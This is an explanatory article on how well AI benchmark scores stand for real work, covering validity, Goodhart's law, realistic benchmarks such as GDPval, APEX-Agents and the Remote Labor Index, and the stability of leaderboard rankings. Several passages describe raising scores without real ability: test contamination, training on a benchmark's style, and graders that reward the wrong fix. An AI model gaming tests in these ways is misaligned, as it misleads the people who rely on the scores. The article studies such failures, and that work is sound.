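# Proxy metrics in AI evaluation: realistic benchmarks and leaderboard rankings

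## What a benchmark score stands in for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people run on many models to compare them. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use the scores to choose between models. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose. Few people who use the scores care about the benchmark's tasks themselves. They use the scores as a proxy for how well a model would do some other piece of work.

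A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, which is called the target. Here the target is the quality and value of the work an AI system does in actual use. Many benchmarks consist of exam questions or puzzles, but a realistic benchmark takes its tasks, materials and standard of success from paid work, or models them on it. A score on such a benchmark is plausibly a better proxy for the target than a model's place in a general ranking, but this is harder to show, because there are many reasons a score might not reflect how well a model does a job.

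### One task, from prompt to score

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an invented example in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A program has a security hole that lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty. A model receives a prompt describing the hole and tries to fix it by opening files, editing code and running tests. A model that uses tools over many steps like this is called an agent. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software that supplies the tools and instructions, carries out its commands and sets limits. This software is called the scaffold (Anthropic also uses the word "harness"). Any score measures the model and the scaffold together, and the same model may do better or worse in a different scaffold.

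When the agent stops, a grader decides whether it succeeded. The grader can be a test suite, a human expert or another model. In this example, two automatic tests check that the program now rejects an empty password and a missing one. For illustration, Anthropic adds several more graders, including a second model that rates the code's quality and a check that the security log recorded the blocked login. In practice, according to the guide, coding evaluations usually use only correctness tests and a model's rating of the code.

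If there are 100 such tasks and the agent passes 70, its score is 70%. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark built from real bug reports, works in much this way. A leaderboard is a published table of many models' scores, with the highest at the top. Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes instead.

### Two kinds of validity

The 70% score measures performance on 100 tasks. Whether it is evidence of anything beyond those tasks is a question of validity, a concept AI researchers borrowed from psychologists, who had to work out what an intelligence test shows about a person.

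Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Bean, Hafner and colleagues' *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* gives the example of puzzle games that tell players they are smarter than most chief executives. Such a game measures how fast someone finishes a sudoku, and if that is not what we mean by intelligence, it has poor construct validity as an intelligence test. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues' *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critiques, describes a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately. The model had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

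Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts an outcome outside the test. For the coding benchmark, the outcome might be the share of an agent's fixes that a company's programmers accept over the following months. A test can have high predictive validity but low construct validity. A general-knowledge quiz is a poor measure of programming skill, yet it might still forecast which model programs better, because the developers who build the most capable models tend to improve them in many areas at once. That forecast may be enough for a buyer, but it will not satisfy someone trying to find out why a model fails.

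The further a claim goes beyond what a benchmark tests, the more evidence it needs in addition to the score. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score gives far more support to the modest further claim that it can do linear algebra exercises from a textbook than to the much larger claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

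### From passing the tasks to doing the job

The educational-testing theorist Michael Kane treats validity as a chain of inferences, each needing its own support. For the coding agent, the chain is roughly as follows.

1. Scoring: the agent passed 70 of 100 tasks, so it really did solve 70 of them.
2. Generalisation: it would solve about 70% of other tasks of the same sort.
3. Extrapolation: it would fix about that share of the bugs in our company's software.
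4. Decision: we should therefore give it the bugs.

Scoring fails when the grader rewards the wrong thing. If no test covers legitimate users, an agent could pass both password tests with a clumsy patch that locks those users out. Graders also reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 was marked wrong in a simulated airline booking because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks on a computer's command line, auditors found that a task's instructions could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests checked for it in only one place.

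Chance limits how far a benchmark score generalises. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, its score will fall between about 61 and 79 in 95 runs out of 100. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who adjust a scaffold, see the overall benchmark result shift slightly and cannot tell what caused it. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, chance alone could explain such a shift. The American standards agency NIST now distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, ExecutiveGov reports, and evaluators have to calculate them differently. An average score also hides how consistent an agent is. As Anthropic points out, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), which matters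 to customers who expect the same service every day.

Unrepresentative tasks make it harder to extrapolate from a benchmark score to real work. Eriksson and colleagues cite the complaint by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Similarly, bugs in a public benchmark may come with clear descriptions and ready-made tests, which the bugs in a company's own neglected software do not. Adding tasks to a benchmark does not help if they all have the same defect.

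The decision depends on things that no score measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a decision based on scores is sound only if the rule behind it reflects what is useful, treats different groups fairly and does no wider harm. For example, a coding agent that is right 70% of the time may save hours if a programmer can check each fix in a minute, but it may be worse than having no agent if a bad fix goes unnoticed until a customer loses money.

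Kane argues that strong evidence for one link does not make up for weakness in another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that every link can be sound and still not connect to the next. For example, one study may test a bare model on legal questions with the relevant texts supplied, while another tests memos drafted by a product with search and then corrected by lawyers. Both concern "legal reasoning", but the second result cannot be inferred from the first, because the system, the tasks and the outcome are all different. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of invented material, based on how they had built them, but researchers later found such material in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

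*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, uses Kane's scheme to audit a capability scale based on benchmark scores. Scoring failed because six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested worked differently for models released in different years, as would be expected if some models had already seen the questions. Generalisation remained unproven, and extrapolation passed. Part of the evidence for extrapolation is that newer models score higher on the scale (a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models). This evidence is somewhat suspect, since the same would be true if developers had merely become better at benchmarks. The scale also tracked two outside criteria, which is better evidence.

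### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone leans on it to control things. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is whatever people aim at. For a benchmark that is the score, which is to say the proxy.)

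*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart failures into four types. For readers of benchmarks, the most important distinction is between failures caused by selecting high scorers and those caused by trying to raise scores.

Selecting the top-scoring model can overstate how good it is, even if nobody has gamed the benchmark. A model's score can be written as *M* = *G* + *e*, where *G* is how good the model really is and *e* is error. Choosing the highest *M* favours a high *e* as well as a high *G*. If ten models each have the same 70% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, the best score among them will be about 77% on average, though the model that gets it is no better than the other nine. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the more familiar example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

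If *G* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate of *G* lies between the average score and the model's own score. The larger the share of the variation in scores that comes from *G*, the closer the estimate is to the model's own score. If that share is 0.8 and the average model scores 60, a model that scores 80 probably has a *G* of about 76. When the error is pure luck, the share is the test's reliability, which is the part of the variation that would recur on a fresh set of similar tasks. Under these assumptions, the top scorer is still the best choice, but its *G* is probably lower than its score. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme quality, the relation reverses among the top scorers, and a higher score goes with a lower *G*.

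Effort works differently because it changes the score itself. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who alters pupils' grades, which raises the numbers without anyone learning anything. Drilling pupils in exam technique is a milder version, and AI developers can do the equivalent by training a model on tasks in a benchmark's style. Scores can also rise unintentionally when a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It regularly solved those added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later.

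A second run on fresh tasks will usually reveal whether a model scored well by luck or by memorising the answers. But a model whose developers trained it on the style of the test will do well on the fresh tasks too, and may be no better at the work the benchmark stands in for, so detecting this takes evidence from outside the benchmark.

### How often anyone checks

Most people who build benchmarks do little to check what a score stands in for. The best count comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that appeared to concern benchmarks of language models. A language model screened out the plainly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers went through these, kept 445 and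 answered a long list of questions about each.

Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark had construct validity, and even a paper's own argument that its design captured what users wanted could count. Only 16.0% compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which help readers tell real differences between models from chance. More than a quarter drew at least some of their tasks from convenient material. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics contest that bans calculators. The setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is little guide to performance on problems with awkward numbers.

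Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers recorded only 23 cases in which a paper compared its results with a more realistic setting. In another 119 cases, they noted that the benchmark was itself realistic. The review reports that 31.2% of papers made such a comparison, but that figure appears to combine the two groups. A realistic benchmark may still fail to predict performance on real work, and very few papers tested whether theirs did.

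The review has weaknesses. Where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and many realistic benchmarks come from companies. Still, there is little sign that practice elsewhere was much better. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

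### Rank and level

A benchmark can be realistic and also have a leaderboard, although people often treat the two as alternatives. Freiesleben and Zezulka list a public leaderboard as one of the four parts of a standard machine-learning benchmark, along with the problem, the data and the scoring rule, and realistic benchmarks also come with ranked tables. People disagree about which tasks to score and whether to read the result as a rank or as a level. A rank is a model's position relative to other models, while a level is the score taken at face value, for instance as the share of a job that the model can do acceptably.

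Ranks tend to carry over to new data better than scores do. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark for programs that recognise images. When researchers rebuilt its test set following the original procedure, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a fair guide to which program is better but a poor guide to how often it will be right. This evidence is about image recognition, mostly from one set of pictures to another, and does not show that ranks carry over from a test to a job.

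A company that has already decided to use a model can choose one by rank alone, but a company still deciding whether to use one needs to know how well the models perform in absolute terms. Even the best of ten models may fail at half of its tasks.

There are three main views on how to narrow the gap between a model's benchmark score and its performance on the job. The first is that test builders should match the tasks, files and standard of success to the job as closely as is practical. The second is that people should trust general rankings, especially an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, because a model that does well at most things will probably do well at this job too. The third is that no test is good enough, and that evaluators should record what happens when people use the models in their own jobs.

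## The case for tests that copy real work

People who favour realistic benchmarks are mainly worried about extrapolating from a test score to a job. Suppose a model answers 90% of multiple-choice questions about contract law correctly, and a law firm wants to know whether it can review contracts. The firm has to assume that the model can write a right answer as well as recognise one, find the relevant clause when nobody has pasted it into the question, and turn its findings into a memo a client could use. If the model reviews a real contract from a real folder and a lawyer marks the memo, the firm can drop those assumptions, though it still has to assume that next month's contracts will resemble the ones in the test.

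An inference from test scores to job performance has fewer ways to go wrong when the test differs from the job in fewer ways. If the inference rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59% (0.9⁵). With two such assumptions, it is 81%. Counting differences is a crude way to judge a test, though, because one big difference can matter more than several small ones.

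The companies that build these benchmarks make a similar argument. OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan, quoted in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), welcomed a way to measure how models perform in the real world, "not just on academic tests". Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) argue in *APEX-Agents* that existing tests of agents have a large "sim-to-real gap", meaning that success in the simulation is a poor predictor of success outside it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue in *GDPval* that statistics on adoption and economic growth are slow to show a technology's effects, because a technology can take years or decades to spread, as electricity and computers did. A realistic test can give evidence about a model before many companies have used it.

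### Signs and samples

Psychologists who study hiring had this argument long before AI researchers did. In 1968 Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished "signs" of ability from "samples" of work. A reasoning test is a sign, because the employer uses it to infer some general quality that will help in the job. A typing test for a typist is a sample, because the applicant does a piece of the job. Wernimont and Campbell urged employers to rely more on samples. The terms come from Florence Goodenough, whom Cronbach and Meehl (1955) credit with drawing the distinction in 1950.

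Later research favours work samples, but only slightly. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that work samples have a correlation of 0.54 with job performance, against 0.51 for tests of general mental ability (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Employers only see the performance of people they hire, so researchers adjust such figures upwards to estimate the correlation for all applicants. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that many of these adjustments had been too large, and put the correlations at 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for general mental ability. On those figures, either kind of test accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in performance. These results are about people, and the mix of skills in a language model may be quite different, but they are a reason not to assume that a sample must predict much better than a sign.

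### GDPval: a quotation for medical equipment

OpenAI released the GDPval benchmark in September 2025, naming it after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. To find these, they had a language model label each occupation's tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on important and frequent ones. The 44 selected occupations include compliance officers, film editors and estate agents, and people in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

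OpenAI then hired people from these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, to write tasks based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, usually some files, and a professional's finished work. At least three people reviewed every task, partly to confirm that someone else in the same occupation could complete it with the information given. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

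*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, which Brand and Burnham (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI, summarises one of the published tasks. The model plays an account manager at a company that makes medical equipment. It receives a spreadsheet of prices and a prospective client's request for a quotation. It has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and produce the quotation as a spreadsheet.

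Someone with experience of the occupation then compares the model's work with the professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%.

The graders could sometimes guess who had done the work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok, xAI's model, occasionally mentioned its own name. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that appearance may also have swayed the graders, since Claude did much better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text.

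### APEX-Agents: one ratio in a folder of files

In GDPval, someone has already picked out the files the model needs. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, designed APEX-Agents so that agents have to find the right files themselves. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 people in these fields how they spend their working time and used the answers to decide what the tasks should involve.

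Next, teams of experts acted out whole projects, which Mercor calls worlds. In one, a consulting firm plans a wellness company's expansion into new countries. The experts took roles such as partner and analyst, and one played the customer. Over five to ten days they exchanged emails, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. The 33 worlds average 166 files each. Agents can open the files with the usual office applications but cannot search the web.

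Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using a world's files. They could try a draft task on leading models and then make it harder. This keeps the benchmark from being too easy, but Brand and Burnham point out that it may also have made the tasks less typical of the job.

In the example that Vidgen and colleagues print, which they chose because it is short, an agent must find the price-to-earnings ratio of a company with the stock ticker KVUE. The share price must come from a discounted cash flow model, which estimates a company's value from the cash it should generate in future. The earnings per share must come from the annual accounts dated 23 December 2025, and must be the diluted figure, which allows for shares the company may still have to issue. The agent has to find both documents, pick the correct number from each and divide the price by the earnings. If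 the price were $24 and the earnings 80 cents a share, the answer would be 30.00. The arithmetic is simple, but an agent that opens last year's accounts or takes the wrong earnings figure will fail.

For each task, the experts wrote a rubric, a list of about four statements on average that must be true of a good answer. A second language model checks each statement, and the agent passes only if all of them are true. To check that the tasks were fair, Mercor asked experts who hadn't seen them before to do 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average. This revealed minor problems in 10% of those tasks, and Mercor then looked for the same problems in the rest. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in the original paper, passing 24.0% of the tasks.

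### The Remote Labor Index: an engagement ring

Experts wrote the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents for those benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI instead bought work that freelancers had already done. Scale AI says freelance projects give "the clearest possible view" of what agents can do on their own, because each comes with a brief, a price and a finished product.

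Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They dropped categories where the work involves physical labour, takes a long time to show results (such as improving a website's search ranking) or is hard for an evaluator to inspect in a web browser (such as back-end web programming). For the remaining 43 categories they hired 358 freelancers, who supplied 550 projects for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking, and with some projects from outside Upwork, the final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. Ten are public, and the rest are private to keep them out of training data.

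One project comes from a client who wanted to see the emerald-cut stone in their engagement ring replaced with a marquise-cut one, which is a pointed oval. The agent receives a photograph and a table of specifications, and must deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether the agent's work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

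The benchmark's main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The ring shows how strict the standard is. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in mid-2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 designed a much better ring than earlier models had. But the prongs that hold the stone were still crude, and the Center thinks a client would have rejected the work.

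### Different kinds of realism

Brand and Burnham compared the three benchmarks in February 2026. The table is based mainly on their review.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Source of tasks | Experts, drawing on past work | Experts, within acted-out projects | Mostly real freelance projects |
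| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Interaction during the task | None | None | None |
| Standard of success | At least as good as a professional's work | Meets every item in a rubric | A client would accept it, and it is as good as a professional's work |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

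Each of the three benchmarks is strongest on a different aspect of realism. The tasks in the Remote Labor Index are the most clearly real, since most of its projects come from jobs that clients paid for. APEX-Agents has the most realistic working environment, although Brand and Burnham cannot say how closely its deliberate mess resembles a real company's. GDPval covers the widest range of occupations.

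The average times are less reliable than they look because a few very long tasks raise them. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took 11.5 hours or less. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 7 hours for GDPval in their text, but their table for the full set lists a mean of 8.6 hours, a median of 4 and a maximum of 605.

There is some evidence that copying these features is worth the effort. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised benchmark that Mercor released in September 2026. Some of the details needed for a task, such as the firm's preferred method of calculation, were in the world's emails and documents, and every agent was told that it could find relevant information there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Those two models did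 considerably better when they searched. A benchmark that puts everything in the prompt would not have revealed this weakness, which an employer would want to know about.

An OpenAI experiment on GDPval supports the same conclusion. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

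The experts who graded GDPval rated 89% of its original prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear as they would expect instructions at work to be. An account manager, for example, may well receive a precise request for a quotation. But the same account manager also has to notice when a client has stopped getting in touch and decide what to do about it, and GDPval includes no tasks like that.

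### Why the scores differ so much

The main objection to this view is that you can know a benchmark is realistic and still know little about what a score on it means. In February 2026, the top scores on three realistic benchmarks in the table were 74%, 30% and 4%, so the best models could do most of the work or almost none of it, depending on the benchmark.

Brand and Burnham give two reasons for the very low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Its projects take people much longer, and models are generally worse at images, sound and video than at text. The second reason looks stronger. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet its top score was far below GDPval's. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But in mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index were flat or rose slightly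 with the time a project had taken a professional. Models failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

Results also depend on the scoring rule. Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of tasks on an average attempt, 36.7% at least once in eight attempts, and only 13.4% all eight times. On average, its answers satisfied 39.5% of the items in a task's rubric. A company could reasonably care about any of these figures. Partly correct answers have some value if a person will check and finish the work, but if nobody will check it, the 13.4% may be the most relevant figure.

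The other two benchmarks have similar complications. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but these were cheaper than average, so it earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. In GDPval, a model can lose to a professional and still produce acceptable work. When OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic.

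Defenders of realistic benchmarks reasonably reply that drafting a quotation and designing a ring are different jobs, so there is no reason to expect one score for both. On this view, a bank should look at a benchmark of banking tasks and ignore one of animation projects. Their argument was always that a test should resemble a particular job, and a single score for "real work" would not help anyone with a particular job in mind.

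This reply only partly answers the objection, because a model's scores can also differ widely between benchmarks in the same field. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a page of results from November 2026, shows Google's Gemini 4 Argon passing 82.4% of APEX-Agents and scoring 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys. Law makes up only a third of APEX-Agents, but even if the model had passed every banking and consulting task, it would have needed to pass about 47% of the law tasks to reach 82.4% overall (3 × 82.4 − 200 = 47.2). One likely reason for the gap is that Harvey LAB grades finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts, while most tasks in the original APEX-Agents require a short written answer. A law firm would have to look at the tasks to know which score to use.

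### The newest scores

Scores on all three benchmarks have risen since February, but the increases are hard to interpret because the tests and the way people run them have also changed.

The Remote Labor Index has changed least. The Center for AI Safety reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, ahead of 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a top score of 16.1% on 6 July. The projects and the standard were the same as before, but the agents had better software and more time, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

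The top score on APEX-Agents has risen from 30% to 84.2%, which Gemini 4 Carbon reached in November 2026. The newer score seems to be on the revised version, which has 80 tasks in each field instead of 160. Bennett and colleagues removed ambiguities so that every task has one correct answer, and they say that clearer tasks raised scores overall. They also stopped giving agents credit for offering several answers, which lowered some scores. Much of the rise from 30% probably reflects greater ability, but some of it seems to come from the clearer tasks. Changes in the test probably contributed less to the increase from 68.6% to 84.2% between the September release and November.

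The top GDPval score in February was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, and in March OpenAI reported about 83% for GPT-5.4. When a later family of models launched in July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gave results on GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1,748 and Fable 5 about 1,760. These are Elo ratings, also used in chess, and are calculated by comparing models' work in pairs. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA leaves the professional's work out of these comparisons, so its ratings can rank models but cannot show how often a model does as well as a person. Mercor has run the public GDPval tasks itself and reports 88.3% for Opus 5.5, but it does not state how it graded them, so the result may not be comparable with OpenAI's.

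### One request and one delivery

In all three benchmarks, unlike in most jobs, the agent receives one request, works alone and hands in one result. Under the APEX-Agents instructions, the agent "cannot ask for help or further clarification". Mazeika and colleagues left out freelance projects that involve working with a client or in a team, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. Brand and Burnham add that none of the tasks has much company context, with no long-standing policy to remember and no strategy that the work has to fit.

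In Mercor's survey, bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 47% of their time on the core activities that APEX-Agents draws on and another 28% on meetings and communication. Passing every task in the benchmark would not show how a model would handle a meeting with an unhappy client.

Working without a client probably makes the tests easier for an agent in some ways and harder in others. The briefs in the Remote Labor Index come from freelancers who had already finished the job, and the researchers went back to them when something was missing. An agent therefore starts with complete materials, which a freelancer may have to ask for. But a client who disliked the prongs on a ring would normally say so and get a corrected version, while the agent gets no chance to make corrections. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so a score of 15.8% could overstate or understate the share of such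 projects an agent could complete for a real client.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on these benchmarks would not show that AI could take over whole professions. They expect a change more like the one programmers have already seen, in which people hand over more of the work and spend more time planning it and checking the results. They also expect models that score higher to be more useful in practice. That is plausible, but their review compares how the tests work and does not check this prediction against real use.

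## The case for general rankings

People who trust general rankings argue that a company choosing between models needs to know only their order. On this view, much of the difficulty with realistic benchmarks disappears, because benchmarks that give scores as different as 74% and 4% may still rank the models in the same order.

A fault that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking. If a grader is so strict that every model loses 10 points, all the scores are wrong but the best model still comes first. More generally, if every model's score is the same increasing function of its ability, ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by ability, even if the function is unknown. Apart from chance, the ranking is wrong only when a fault affects some models more than others. For example, one developer may have trained its model on tasks much like the test's while another has not.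 The case for rankings therefore depends on how common these uneven faults are.

### Why flawed benchmarks worked

Moritz Hardt, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the fullest case for rankings in a 2026 book on benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the institute's article about the book, he accepts the usual complaints, including that developers overfit their models to benchmarks and that results do not carry over to the real world. He is puzzled that benchmarks worked anyway. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test data away so that nobody could tune a program to it. Instead, they put the data online and competed over it for years, and image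 recognition improved enormously.

The gains went beyond the tests. Benjamin Recht, who has written a textbook with Hardt, argues in a post on longform.social that the ImageNet competition is the reason researchers now use neural networks instead of other methods. He also cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. It became known through a competition, and its developers later won a Nobel Prize.

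Hardt's explanation is that the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks is rankings, because they carry over to new data when scores do not.

### The ImageNet replication

The main evidence for this is the rebuilt ImageNet test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new pictures from around the same period as the originals and from the same photo site, Flickr. Workers from the same online marketplace checked the labels, following the original instructions. Recht and colleagues then ran image classifiers from about a decade of research on both sets. The results for five of them follow.

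| Program | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Across all the programs, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so 80% became about 69% and 60% became about 46%. The 1.11 reflects that the latest programs lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. This counts against the obvious explanation for the drop, that researchers had tuned their programs to the old pictures, because the latest programs came after the most tuning and should then have lost the most. Chance could explain a drop of only about one point.

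Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. When they used only the easiest pictures they had collected, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. A harder test affects every program in much the same way, so the order hardly changed.

The order was less stable at the top of the table. PNASNet fell from first place to third, and NASNet rose from fourth to first. They had been only 0.4 points apart, which is within the margin of error. The replication is good evidence that a program with 83% accuracy is better than one with 57%. But many buyers are choosing among the top few, and the replication gives them little reason to prefer the program in first place to the one in fourth.

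Recht and colleagues kept the new test as close as they could to the old one, but Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, deliberately made theirs as different as possible. They kept ImageNet's size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each, but chose unrelated categories and collected pictures from the web automatically by their captions, with nobody checking the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new pictures, with an equal tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, against 57% to 85% on ImageNet, yet the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets.

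This result comes from comparing designs that all learned from the same pictures, whereas a buyer compares finished models. Salaudeen emphasizes this difference in the 2026 lecture slides *What Benchmarks Really Measure*. A test that is far from any practical use can still show which method is better, but using it to judge how useful a particular model is can be "arbitrarily misleading" unless the test matches the use.

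Rankings also become less informative as scores approach the ceiling. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares programs' accuracy under ImageNet's original labels with their accuracy under revised ones. The two figures rose together closely among the lower-scoring half of the programs, but the link weakened among the rest, and several programs agreed with the revised labels more often than the original labels did. At that stage, a program can lose marks for a correct answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention MNIST, an older test of reading handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87%, leaving almost no difference in accuracy to rank.

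### Why rankings of language models disagree

ImageNet models mostly learned from the same pictures, but language models learn from huge and often secret collections of text. Some of these collections may contain much more material resembling a given test than others. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call the use of such material training on the test task. They do not regard it as malpractice, unlike training on the test's own questions, but some models do it more than others, which can change their ranking. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student beats a better one by cramming.

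Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to correct for models' unequal preparation for benchmarks. They first ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Then, for each benchmark, they gave every model extra training on the same practice questions and ranked the models again.

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of models that they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After the extra training, the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about three-quarters of pairs of models before the extra training and 88% after it. Even benchmarks in the same subject had not agreed especially well before. Tau for the two mathematics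 benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

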